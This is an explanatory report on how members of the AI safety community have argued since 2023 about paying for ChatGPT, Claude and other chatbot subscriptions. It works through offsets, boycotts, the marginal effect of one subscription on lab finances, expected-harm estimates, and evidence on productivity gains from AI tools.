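# Should people worried about AI risk pay for ChatGPT, Claude and other AI models? The debate in the AI safety community since 2023

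## The question, the people asking it and the choices they had

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to them, mostly as monthly subscriptions. Since the first subscription went on sale in February 2023, people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have argued over whether to buy one. They would usually pay $20 a month to a company whose work they think is dangerous, for a tool that many of them find very useful, sometimes for making AI safer.

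The debate is taking place within the AI safety community, made up of researchers, advocates, donors and forum writers whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI. The community has no membership list or agreed doctrine, and it holds much of its discussion in public on two websites that share many writers. LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, is a forum about reasoning and decision-making where the dangers of AI have been a main subject for years. The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. EA Forum readers in particular are used to asking what a given sum of money achieves, which helps explain why a $20 charge prompted so many calculations.

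Some members of the community think that frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, endanger everyone. In *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?* (2025), the forum writer Michael Dickens argues that a lab spends part of its revenue on more powerful systems, that somebody eventually builds a superintelligent one, and that this system has a good chance of being misaligned (pursuing aims its makers never intended) and killing everyone. On this view, a subscription makes that happen slightly sooner. The community calls this danger existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

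People who believe all this may still choose to subscribe. In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, Ladish (2023) calls OpenAI and, to varying degrees, other labs reckless for releasing ever larger systems before anyone understands them well enough to be confident they are safe. Ladish still pays OpenAI, and thinks it would be bad for the world if conscientious people went without these tools.

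### What was on sale

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview. On 1 February 2023 it added a paid plan, ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023), subscribers could use ChatGPT at busy times, got faster replies and received new features first, and customers outside the United States could join from 10 February. The company said subscriptions would help support the free version, which remained available, so people who refused to pay that month gave up little more than some convenience.

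That changed on 14 March, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. OpenAI put it at the 90th percentile on the bar exam, against the 10th for ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI releases major new chatbot engine* (2023) reported that Plus subscribers would get it first, in limited capacity. Refusing to pay now meant giving up the best model in ChatGPT. People could still use GPT-4 for free in Bing Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, as Search Engine Land's *OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Bing Chat upgraded* noted. Few people seem to have paid to use GPT-4. In December 2023 Willison (2023) quoted the business professor Ethan Mollick, who had been asking audiences for a show of hands and found that nearly everyone had used the free ChatGPT but almost nobody had used GPT-4.

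People could also pay for a model by the amount they used, instead of by the month, through a programming interface (API). This suits developers, but a light user willing to set it up could spend far less than $20 a month. Prices were also falling. In March 2023 the data scientist Max Woolf pointed out that ChatGPT's API cost a tenth as much as OpenAI's older GPT-3 Da Vinci model and seemed at least as capable (cited in Willison, 2023).

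Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which presents itself as the more safety-minded company, followed with Claude Pro on 7 September 2023. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Pro* (2023) gives the price as $20 in the United States and £18 in the United Kingdom, the only two countries where people could buy it at first. Google also had a paid plan for Gemini by May 2024, when the person who asked *What would stop you from paying for an LLM?* on LessWrong mentioned paying for it.

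OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pro on 5 December 2024, at $200 a month, with unlimited access to its most powerful models (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*). Anthropic followed on 9 April 2025 with Claude Max, at $100 or $200 a month depending on use (Bloomberg, 2025, *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Offers $200 Monthly Chatbot Subscription*). A heavy user could now pay $2,400 a year instead of $240. In June 2026, Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan?* still listed the standard plan, Claude Pro, at $20 a month in the United States, with a discount for paying yearly and a separate charge for any use of the API. The forum debate has mostly been about plans at around this price.

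### Why the question was new

Before 2023, people worried about AI had few occasions to pay for it. Search engines, phones and social media feeds already used machine learning, but users weren't billed for it separately. Developers had been paying for GPT-3 through OpenAI's API for some time, but ChatGPT Plus let anyone with a bank card pay a frontier lab every month for the model itself, and cancel if they chose to.

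Until then, members of the AI safety community had dealt with the labs as critics and colleagues, and in some cases as employees or funders. Now they could also be customers, and they had to decide what obligations came with that. Many compared their choice to that of vegans who refuse meat or climate activists who refuse to fly. Those groups had had decades to work out what personal refusal was for, while the AI safety community had six weeks between the launch of ChatGPT Plus and the release of GPT-4.

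In 2023, a LessWrong user called nem asked, *Is it a bad idea to pay for GPT-4?* Nem did not want to speed up an arms race between AI companies, and thought that paying for GPT-4 looked like a perfect way to be "a raindrop in a dangerous flood". But nem found GPT-4 very useful, personally and at work, and knowing how language models behave would help with a career in AI safety, which nem was strongly considering.

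Nem planned to pay OpenAI $20 a month for GPT-4 and donate the same amount to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that researches AI risk and has warned about it for longer than almost anyone. Nem would think of GPT-4 as costing $40 a month, with half going to AI safety research. Nem asked whether this was indefensible and, if it was a good idea, whether people with the same qualms should promote it to one another.

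The raindrop image doesn't help decide whether a single purchase matters, because each raindrop adds almost nothing to a flood, yet the flood is made entirely of raindrops. Most of the replies addressed that question, and several people thought the effect of one subscription was negligible. Even if they were right, nem's other questions would remain. A tool may or may not be useful enough to justify a small harm. A donation to MIRI may or may not offset a payment to OpenAI, and may be worth making either way. Advice that is harmless for one person to follow could have a different effect if a whole community follows it.

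### Six choices

Someone in nem's position can do six things, and the threads contain people who argue for each of them.

The first is simply to pay. Ladish does not ask people worried about existential risk to hold back from subscribing, even if they give nothing to charity in return. Thomas Kwa, answering the LessWrong question *How should one feel morally about using chatbots?*, goes further and calls it a no-brainer to use chatbots and feel fine about it, given a productivity gain of several percentage points. (Kwa was writing about use in general, paid or unpaid.)

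Others pay for a model and also make an offset, a donation meant to cancel the harm done by the purchase. The simplest version is nem's plan to donate a dollar for every dollar spent. Ladish proposed the same ratio for ChatGPT Plus, and Dickens settled on it for Claude.

People can also use the models without paying. One commenter in the May 2024 thread *What would stop you from paying for an LLM?* relied on Microsoft's Copilot, the coding assistant Codeium and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models side by side. The commenter was slightly worried that even free use might add to the race between companies, but not enough to stop. Anyone can also download open-weight models and run them without paying the developer. One person answering *How can I use AI without increasing AI risk?* gives no money to OpenAI and similar companies, and would use an open model if they had to use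 AI.

A fourth option is switching the subscription to a lab the buyer trusts more, which in practice has nearly always meant leaving OpenAI for Anthropic. In February 2026 Hazem Hassan, commenting on *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* (Laing 2026), reported moving $20 a month from ChatGPT Plus to Claude Pro and judged the change most likely harmless and probably good. Switching only makes sense to people who see a real difference between the labs. Another commenter, in the May 2024 thread, saw no difference worth paying for because they thought every organisation selling access was taking part in a highly unsafe race, whatever it claimed.

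That commenter practises abstention, meaning an individual's refusal to pay. Some abstainers also refuse to use the models at all. Alexei, who also answered *How should one feel morally about using chatbots?*, does not use ChatGPT or anything like it, and describes this as a moral choice about how to live, much as most vegans see veganism.

Last, people can join a boycott, an organised refusal to buy that is meant to change what a company does. A boycott needs other people and usually a demand, but it can be hard to distinguish from abstaining. Peter McCluskey cancelled a ChatGPT subscription in June 2024 and published his reasons as Bayesian Investor's *Boycott OpenAI* (2024). He expected the lost subscriptions to have little influence on the company, but hoped to discourage good researchers from working there. The first mass campaign was QuitGPT. According to Genetic Literacy Project's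 *Viewpoint* (2026), young activists in the United States, most of them from outside the AI safety community, organised it in late January 2026. Futurism reported that the campaign soon counted more than 700,000 supporters.

People combine these choices, and it is ordinary to cancel ChatGPT as part of a boycott and buy Claude at the same time. Not all six were available from the start. In March 2023 nem could not have spent the $20 on Claude instead, because Anthropic did not yet sell a subscription. In May 2024 a LessWrong user gave Claude's arrival in Europe as one reason for dropping ChatGPT. Cancelling ChatGPT also came to mean giving up less. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Boycott OpenAI* wrote that GPT-4o, which seemed about as powerful as GPT-4, was now free, so it was a good time to cancel. A year earlier, only subscribers could use GPT-4 in ChatGPT.

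### The main threads, 2023 to 2026

The discussion has tended to pick up after news. GPT-4's release prompted the earliest threads. A second round came in May and June 2024, after safety researchers left OpenAI and the company dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. A third came in February 2026, amid anger over OpenAI's military work and its ties to the Trump administration.

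- 2023, after GPT-4's release on 14 March, LessWrong: *Is it a bad idea to pay for GPT-4?* Nem proposes paying OpenAI and MIRI equal sums.
- 16 March 2023, EA Forum: *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*. Ladish pledges $480 to two nonprofits to match two years of Plus.
- Before June 2024, LessWrong: *How can I use AI without increasing AI risk?* A user who barely touches AI tools worries about falling behind people with no such scruples.
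- May 2024, LessWrong: *What would stop you from paying for an LLM?* Several people explain why they have cancelled or never paid.
- 20 May 2024, EA Forum: adekcz (2024), in *Cancelling GPT subscription*, says that paying OpenAI has gone from debatable to unjustifiable.
- 18 June 2024, LessWrong and McCluskey's blog: *Boycott OpenAI*. McCluskey objects to OpenAI's treatment of departing employees and to what he calls Sam Altman's pattern of lying.
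- By October 2024, LessWrong: *OpenAI boycott revisit*. The proposal is a petition in which each signer chooses what OpenAI must do to win them back.
- 4 October 2025, EA Forum: *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?* Dickens estimates 87 cents in donations for every dollar spent.
- 25 February 2026, EA Forum: *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*. Nick Laing brings the historian Rutger Bregman's call for a boycott to the forum, and commenters argue about switching and free accounts.

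## Whether one subscription changes what a company does

The people who told nem that one subscription was negligible were talking about its marginal effect, or how much one person's decision to pay changes what a lab does. Whether they were right depends on how a lab pays for its work and what limits its growth, and both have changed a lot since 2023.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion by the end of September and about the same two months later (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). On 2 December the company said that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers. It had announced 50 million in February, but that figure counted only consumers,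 and the new one includes business plans (Kowalski, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*, 2026). OpenAI has not said how the total divides between consumer and business plans (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026).

Anthropic now earns more revenue than OpenAI. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The comparison slightly overstates Anthropic's lead because Anthropic counts all the sales it makes through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. In November, Anthropic put its annualized revenue at $81 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

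Individual subscribers matter less to Anthropic than these totals suggest. Businesses paying by usage supplied about $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found in the prospectus for its stock market listing. If every remaining dollar had come from $20 plans, Anthropic would have had about 26 million individual subscribers. (Some of that money came from the $100 and $200 plans, so this is only a rough guide.)

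A $240-a-year subscription provides about one part in 210 million of OpenAI's revenue, or one part in 340 million of Anthropic's.

### How $20 could speed up AI development

A subscription affects a company most directly by giving it money, which it can spend on more of the specialised chips that training a frontier model requires in huge numbers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, and another $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to Kahn. The spending on research and future models was about 60 cents for each dollar of revenue, or $12 of a $20 subscription.

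That is an average, though, and an additional dollar may have much less effect. Labs commit to computing long before the subscription money comes in. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases, and must pay much of that even if its customers use little. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending commitments at nearly $900 billion. Executives sign contracts of that size based on the revenue they expect years from now, so a subscription may affect a lab's revenue forecast more than this month's supply of chips.

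Subscriptions also give investors evidence of demand. In the May 2024 thread *What would stop you from paying for an LLM?*, one commenter guessed that labs gained more from showing growth and "willingness to pay" than from the money itself. Investors do watch these numbers closely. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that prediction markets marked Anthropic down by around 4% when its quarterly growth slowed to about 45%, which would still be very high for almost any other company. Mowshowitz thinks the fall would have been larger if people hadn't already known that Anthropic had had a rough few months.

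The last possibility is that a subscription affects staff morale. One person answering nem wondered whether $60 a quarter could make OpenAI's revenue round up to a nicer number, leading somebody on the team to work slightly harder on making the models more capable. This could happen in principle, but if staff see revenue to the nearest $100 million, a $60 payment has only about a one in 1.7 million chance of changing the figure they see, and the boost to morale would be slight. Nobody in the threads offered evidence that rounding has this effect. A public cancellation might affect morale more than the lost revenue would, which was roughly Peter McCluskey's hope in *Boycott OpenAI*.

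### The case that the effect is nil

In 2023 one commenter told nem that OpenAI wasn't funding-constrained "in any real way", meaning that it would not have done more with more money. Brendan Long gave the fullest version of this argument in answer to *How should one feel morally about using chatbots?* Long thinks it would be wrong to use a technology if using it could itself cause an existential catastrophe or sent more resources into building something that could. Long doesn't believe ChatGPT can cause one now. On resources, Long argues that if OpenAI needed another billion dollars, it would raise the money by selling stock.

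On this account, Long's $20 a month slightly raises the price that investors will pay for OpenAI's shares, which benefits its existing shareholders but doesn't change which chips OpenAI buys. When a company issues new shares, each existing shareholder owns a smaller fraction of it, which investors call dilution. Somebody with 50 of a company's 100 shares owns half of it, and after the company sells ten new shares they own about 45%. If each share sells for more, the company can raise the same sum by selling fewer, so existing shareholders keep a larger fraction.

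Long wrote that the answer might change if Long's use of ChatGPT led other people to use it, if Long belonged to a coalition big enough for OpenAI to notice, or if Long spent enough to matter to the company.

This argument has a small weakness even when investors are eager. Labs pay their researchers partly in shares, so a higher share price helps them hire good researchers, which speeds up AI development. The bigger weakness is the assumption that OpenAI can always find buyers for its shares, which looked safe for most of the period but looks much less safe now.

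In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. At the end of October, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had cut the target to about $20 billion during a sell-off in AI investments. By December it was struggling to raise even that, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. Investors disliked how fast the company was spending and how little they could see of its accounts. They also remembered that in September OpenAI had told them to expect annual revenue of $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had said a month before.

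Dina reports that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, a $20 billion round would cover less than two quarters of losses. A company losing money this quickly cannot sell another billion dollars of stock whenever it likes, and what it earns from customers affects how much it can sell.

Anthropic is much closer to the company Long had in mind. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. Its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. In November it went public at $83 a share. The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* put the expected proceeds at about $68.5 billion, and the eventual total was $81 billion, according to Landymore. Another $20 a month would probably sit in a bank account for now.

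Still, $131 billion is a small part of what Anthropic has promised to spend. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet those commitments. It has plenty of money this year but will depend heavily on its customers later, so Long's argument applies better to the effect of a subscription now than to its effect over five years.

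### One part in the number of subscribers

The best reply to this kind of argument came in May 2024, in the comments on adekcz's *Cancelling GPT subscription*. One commenter had the impression that AI companies were not short of funding. Another answered that the companies were constrained by the risk of never earning enough from their products to recover the enormous cost of training them, and that investors would lose much of their enthusiasm if everybody used the free version of ChatGPT. This second commenter suggested thinking of a subscription as raising OpenAI's "real and perceived" ability to make money by 1/n, where n is the number of subscribers, rather than as a gift of $20.

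The commenter describes how labs raise money better than Long does. Investors in an unprofitable company are buying a share of future profits, and paying customers are some of the best evidence that those profits will come. The commenter would have predicted the trouble OpenAI had this autumn.

A single subscription usually has no effect on investors, but its average effect can still be more than zero. No fund manager would change an offer on learning that ChatGPT had 100,000,001 paid plans instead of 100,000,000. Suppose, though, that an extra million subscribers would persuade investors to put in another $200 million. One of those subscribers would tip the decision, and nobody knows in advance which one. Each therefore has about a one in a million chance of causing a $200 million change, or $200 on average.

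Dividing by the number of subscribers also has a drawback, because it makes the subscription sound more important even though it leaves unclear what is being divided. One hundred-millionth of OpenAI's ability to earn is still very small, and the commenter didn't put a dollar value on it.

### A worked example

The illustrative calculation below assumes that investors value a lab at a fixed multiple of its annual revenue and treat a subscriber's $240 like any other revenue, and that the lab sells a fixed fraction of itself. For OpenAI, it uses the $1.25 trillion valuation that The Straits Times reported and the company's target of raising $20 billion, which it may miss. For Anthropic, it uses the valuation and capital figures for its stock market listing, from Landymore.

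| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue at the latest rate | $50 billion | $81 billion |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Valuation as a multiple of revenue | 25 | 18.5 |
| Valuation added by $240 a year | $6,000 | about $4,400 |
| Capital raised | $20 billion | $81 billion |
| Capital raised as a share of valuation | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| Extra capital raised because of $240 a year | $96 | $240 |

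The $6,000 figure, which is likely to alarm a subscriber, is misleading because OpenAI receives money only for the share of itself that it sells. That share is 1.6%, so OpenAI receives $96.

The valuation in fact drops out of the calculation altogether. Write *s* for the yearly subscription, *R* for the lab's annual revenue, *V* for its valuation and *F* for the capital it raises. The subscription adds *s* × *V*/*R* to the valuation, and the lab raises a fraction *F*/*V* of that, so the extra capital is

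*s* × (*V*/*R*) × (*F*/*V*) = *s* × *F*/*R*.

The effect of a subscription depends on how much the lab raises from investors compared with its revenue. Anthropic raised about a year's revenue in its listing, so a year's subscription led to about the same amount again in investment.

There are two other ways to estimate the same number for OpenAI. Dividing the $20 billion funding round by 100 million subscribers, as the EA Forum commenter's argument suggests, gives $200 each. This is about double the first estimate because OpenAI's revenue, including its other sales to businesses, averages $500 per paid plan, while a standard subscriber pays $240. The other estimate uses the events of this autumn, when OpenAI's expected revenue fell by nearly $20 billion and its fundraising target fell by $10 billion. That is about 50 cents less fundraising for each dollar of lost revenue, so a $240 subscription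 would add about $120. This probably overstates the effect, since investors were backing away from AI companies in general.

So a ChatGPT subscriber might pay OpenAI $240 a year and help it raise another $100 to $200. If OpenAI sold a tenth of itself at this valuation instead of 1.6%, the extra capital would be $600. Revenue and adjusted losses together imply that OpenAI was spending about $2,600 a second in the third quarter. At the low end of the first estimate, a year's subscription and the capital it helps raise would cover about an eighth of a second of that spending.

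Long and the EA Forum commenter disagree about who gets the $96, though not necessarily about the figure itself. If OpenAI sells only enough shares to raise a set amount, the higher valuation lets it sell a slightly smaller stake, and existing owners keep roughly $96 in value. If it raises as much as investors will give, the company gets the $96 to spend on chips and salaries. Long's version was probably closer to the truth when investors were offering OpenAI more than it asked for, as they usually did before this year. Now that OpenAI can't fill a smaller round, the commenter's version is closer. The subscription money itself reaches the company in either case, and for a lab losing as much as OpenAI, it replaces money that investors would otherwise have to provide.

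On these numbers, the claim that one subscription does nothing is hard to defend, but an eighth of a second seems too small to worry about unless the stakes are so high that even this matters.

### Subscribers who cost the company money

If a lab loses money on its heaviest users, perhaps a worried person could subscribe, use the model all day and leave the lab poorer. Somebody in the May 2024 LessWrong thread raised a related question, whether labs made any money on subscriptions at all. Going by API prices, that person thought the average subscriber was using far more than $20 of computing. Others doubted this, replying that a few people use these products constantly but most use them much less than LessWrong regulars would imagine. They also suspected that API prices included a large profit, so $20 of use at those prices might cost the lab far less.

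A month later, a commenter on *Boycott OpenAI* asked how the case for a boycott was affected by something they had heard, that OpenAI sometimes lost money answering requests. Someone replied that OpenAI would not answer those requests unless it gained from them overall. To hurt the company by using its service, an opponent would have to understand its business better than it did and send only the requests that harmed it overall.

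That reply is good, but it proves less than it seems to, because a $20-a-month plan can be profitable overall while losing money on some subscribers. Suppose one very heavy user costs the lab $35 a month to serve. The lab loses $180 on that person in a year. If the user's $240 of revenue also helps it raise $96, the lab is still $84 worse off.

The only relevant recent cost figures suggest such users are unusual. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, about 15% of its revenue. The same share of a $20 plan would be $3. The true cost per subscriber is probably higher, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for every request, and people on a flat fee have less reason to limit their use. But it would have to be more than six times as high before Anthropic lost money on the average subscriber.

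OpenAI can lose $10.9 billion in a quarter and still make a profit on most of its subscribers, because the overall loss includes the cost of research and training new models. If a subscriber pays $20 and costs $10 to serve, the subscription reduces the company's loss by $10.

A heavy user who likes the product may also bring in other people, which is one of the exceptions Long allowed for. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers who each generated at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous year, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. One such customer is worth over 400 standard subscriptions, so someone who uses the product heavily to drain a lab's money could undo the effect by mentioning it at work, if their employer then becomes a customer.

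### Could revenue slow a lab down?

One person who answered nem in 2023 suggested that paying might even help, but admitted that the reasoning was "galaxy-brained", forum slang for overly clever. If GPT-4 was already earning billions, OpenAI's executives might see less reason to risk billions more, and a possible disaster, by rushing to train GPT-5. Subscribers might also use so much of OpenAI's computing power that it had to raise its prices, and some outside researchers using the API to make AI more capable could no longer afford it. The commenter thought the realistic effect was minimal either way, even if everybody like nem paid.

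Anthropic's finances count against the suggestion that executives would settle down and enjoy the income. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and it spent four times as much on computing for research and future models as on serving customers. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. The commenter's reasoning is flawed because a lab that stopped at GPT-4 would have lost its subscribers to whichever competitor carried on. Labs with less revenue might still have taken bigger risks to catch up, but nothing in their spending suggests this.

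OpenAI has been making what Dina calls aggressive price cuts. In the short run, subscribers compete with researchers for chips, because a lab can't add a new data centre quickly. Over a year or two, the lab can use subscribers' payments to buy more chips. Anthropic took in almost $7 for every dollar it spent serving customers.

### A tiny chance of a vast harm

Adekcz, who no longer trusted OpenAI after its safety researchers left, accepted that $20 a month had very little effect but thought people should cancel anyway. Adekcz argued that the chance of the money leading to an unsafe AI is minute, but the harm would be human extinction or worse, so the expected harm could still be large. Paying OpenAI, adekcz wrote, might be "by far the most horrific act" that many people regularly commit. Adekcz didn't blame most subscribers, because they don't believe AI is likely to be catastrophic, and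 meant the argument for people who do.

Even a tiny effect from one subscription could matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a full year of OpenAI's revenue raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. A $240 annual ChatGPT Plus subscription is about one part in 210 million of that revenue, so its share of the added risk is about 5 in 100 billion. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 0.4 deaths per year of subscription, not counting people not yet born. Anyone who really believed the one percentage point figure should conclude that this harm far outweighs the benefit of getting help with emails.

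But adekcz never gave a probability, and the estimate depends on it. If OpenAI lost all its revenue, investors might replace some of the money and rival labs would pick up many of its customers, so the added risk could easily be a hundred times smaller. The toll would then be 0.004 of a death. One person who answered nem made a similar argument with a figure of 0.00000001% for $60 a quarter, or 0.8 of a death every three months. That figure seems to be a guess, as almost any number here would be.

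The reasoning also applies to too many other choices. Anyone who applied it consistently would have to worry about buying anything from a company that uses ChatGPT, and a commenter in adekcz's thread pointed out that thousands of people in the supply chains of ordinary goods have subscriptions. Keeping the $240 would also look monstrous if giving it to AI safety research had a slightly better chance of preventing extinction. Adekcz, who trusted Anthropic more, later subscribed to Claude, although paying Anthropic also carries a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

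The same arithmetic can also favour paying. People who expect advanced AI to cure diseases could say that a subscription brings the cures forward by a fraction of a second, which is also a small effect on something enormous. Adekcz's readers mostly think that faster AI is bad on balance, so this wouldn't move them, but the benefit to their own work might. Suppose 1,000 safety researchers together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point a year, as much as OpenAI's revenue raised it in the example above. Each researcher then lowers it by one in 100,000. If a chatbot makes one of them 1% more productive, the extra work lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million, about 2,000 times as much as the subscription raises it. Even if a paid plan gave only a hundredth of that gain over a free one, the good would be about 20 times the harm.

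These figures, like the others, are invented, and a researcher who wanted to keep a subscription would have an incentive to choose generous ones. They also don't apply to subscribers who work in other fields, such as insurance.

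## Productivity as a reason to pay, and how practice changed as models became research tools

Members of the AI safety community who pay for a chatbot usually defend it by pointing to their work. They argue that a paid model makes them more productive at reducing AI risk, and that this does more good than the payment does harm. They also say that using the models teaches them what AI can do, which they need to know if they study it or warn people about it. Finally, they argue that if only worried people abstain, people who aren't worried will get more done and gain influence over how AI develops.

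All three arguments depend on how useful the models are. In 2023 nobody had good evidence that a chatbot helped an experienced researcher. The evidence from late 2026 is much better, and it supports paying for a model far more strongly for some kinds of safety work than for others.

### How much work $20 has to buy

Thomas Kwa called using chatbots a "no-brainer" and reported a productivity gain of several percentage points. Kwa's other reasons were that more than a billion people already use the technology and that a boycott seemed neither feasible nor anywhere near the best thing a worried person could do. In June 2024, a commenter on *Boycott OpenAI* thought that LessWrong users who gave up a chatbot would hurt themselves much more than the company. The commenter advised, without arguing for it, "Use the most powerful AI tools." In adekcz's thread, another person wrote that ChatGPT greatly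 increased their whole team's productivity, and that effective altruists do such valuable work that they should probably keep any tool that helps.

Even a small productivity gain can cover the price. If an organisation spends $150,000 a year to employ a researcher, a $240 annual subscription pays for itself once it makes the researcher 0.16% more productive, which is equivalent to saving 46 seconds in an eight-hour day. A 3% gain would be worth $4,500.

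A bank could make the same calculation, so the defence also requires the extra work to make AI safer. Alexei, who doesn't use chatbots at all, found it "laughable and ironic" to justify them by productivity, given where the technology might lead. That is a fair reply to a subscriber who builds shopping websites. A safety researcher has a better answer, since their extra work is meant to prevent the outcome Alexei fears, but its strength depends on the quality of the research. Adekcz, who compared the excuse to an animal advocate eating factory-farmed meat to save time for helping animals, conceded that the "naive math checks out" but objected on moral grounds.

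One of adekcz's readers pointed out that the people who do most to fight climate change still take international flights, and concluded that it might be right to use GPT only for work, not for entertainment. This follows from the argument, since only the work does any good. But the monthly fee is flat, so a subscriber who gives up the entertainment still pays OpenAI $20 and costs it less to serve.

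The productivity gain from paying also depends on what the person would use otherwise. Kwa was describing chatbots in general, and much of that benefit may have been available for free, especially once free users had GPT-4o. The productivity argument gave no reason to pay to a LessWrong user who reported in May 2024 that the models were useless for their work. The user said the models were usually right about things that were easy to search for and almost always wrong about things that weren't.

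### What people learn by using the models

Nem expected to learn things from using GPT-4 that would be useful for a career in AI safety, and the general point is hard to dispute. Anyone who stopped trying chatbots in May 2024, after finding them wrong on every hard question, would now have a badly outdated picture of what AI can do and would be a poor guide for others.

But regular use doesn't reliably teach people how much the models help them. The best evidence is a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and could use AI only on tasks chosen at random. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to save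 them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The programmers had used the tools for hours and still got the direction of the effect wrong. The trial therefore weakens the case for learning about the tools by using them, and it casts doubt on the gains that people in the threads reported from their own impressions. Kwa's few percentage points are much smaller than the programmers' error.

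Professional testers can find it hard to keep up too. METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task they complete about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this was much too low. Claude Opus 4.5 had managed about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, managed about 12. In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, slightly above Cotra's January forecast. METR had changed the tasks by then, so the match may be partly luck.

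Somebody who only wants to stay familiar with AI doesn't need a permanent subscription. Paying for one month out of every six costs $40 a year instead of $240, and a month is long enough to try a new model on problems the last one failed. Researchers who study how models behave over long tasks need steadier access, but they use the models for work and can justify paying on productivity grounds.

### From a slowdown to refusing to work without AI

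METR measured the 19% slowdown with tools that are now almost two years old. In August 2025, it began trying to repeat the experiment with more developers and newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that the new data was unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers wouldn't take part, as they did not want to work without AI.

A trial will underestimate the benefit of AI if the developers who gain most from it refuse to join. Suppose half of all developers become 50% faster with AI and the other half 10% faster. If everyone in the first half refuses, the trial finds a gain of 10% when the true average is 30%. METR thought developers were probably gaining more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes the passage.

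Timing developers' work had also become harder. Developers now run several agents at once, as METR (2026) noted in its February progress report. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and reading the results. If a developer starts three agents and reviews the work of a fourth, the hours spent on any single task are no longer a good measure of productivity.

METR also asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. At the median, they said AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The difference makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would once have skipped as not worth the time. But the 2025 trial is a reason to doubt both figures.

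In July, Kwa (2026), who works at METR, asked what it implied for research that, according to Anthropic, its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Writing code is only part of the job, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. A simple model, used here for illustration, multiplies code by everything else a researcher does, with each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If the power for code is one-third and everything else stays the same, research output doubles (8^(1/3) = 2). If it is one-half, output rises to about 2.8 times its original level.

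Kwa found that the gain from coding agents was more than twofold in every model considered. The result assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as those people wrote before 2025, which is a strong assumption for AI-written code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did, which shows that METR's staff now use AI for some of their research work.

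Anthropic's researchers aren't typical customers, and neither estimate shows how much a paid plan would help an outsider. But Kwa thought chatbots were an obvious choice when the productivity gain seemed to be a few per cent. If a safety researcher gains even a tenth of what Kwa now estimates at Anthropic, the argument for paying is several times stronger than it was then.

### Which parts of safety research the models help with

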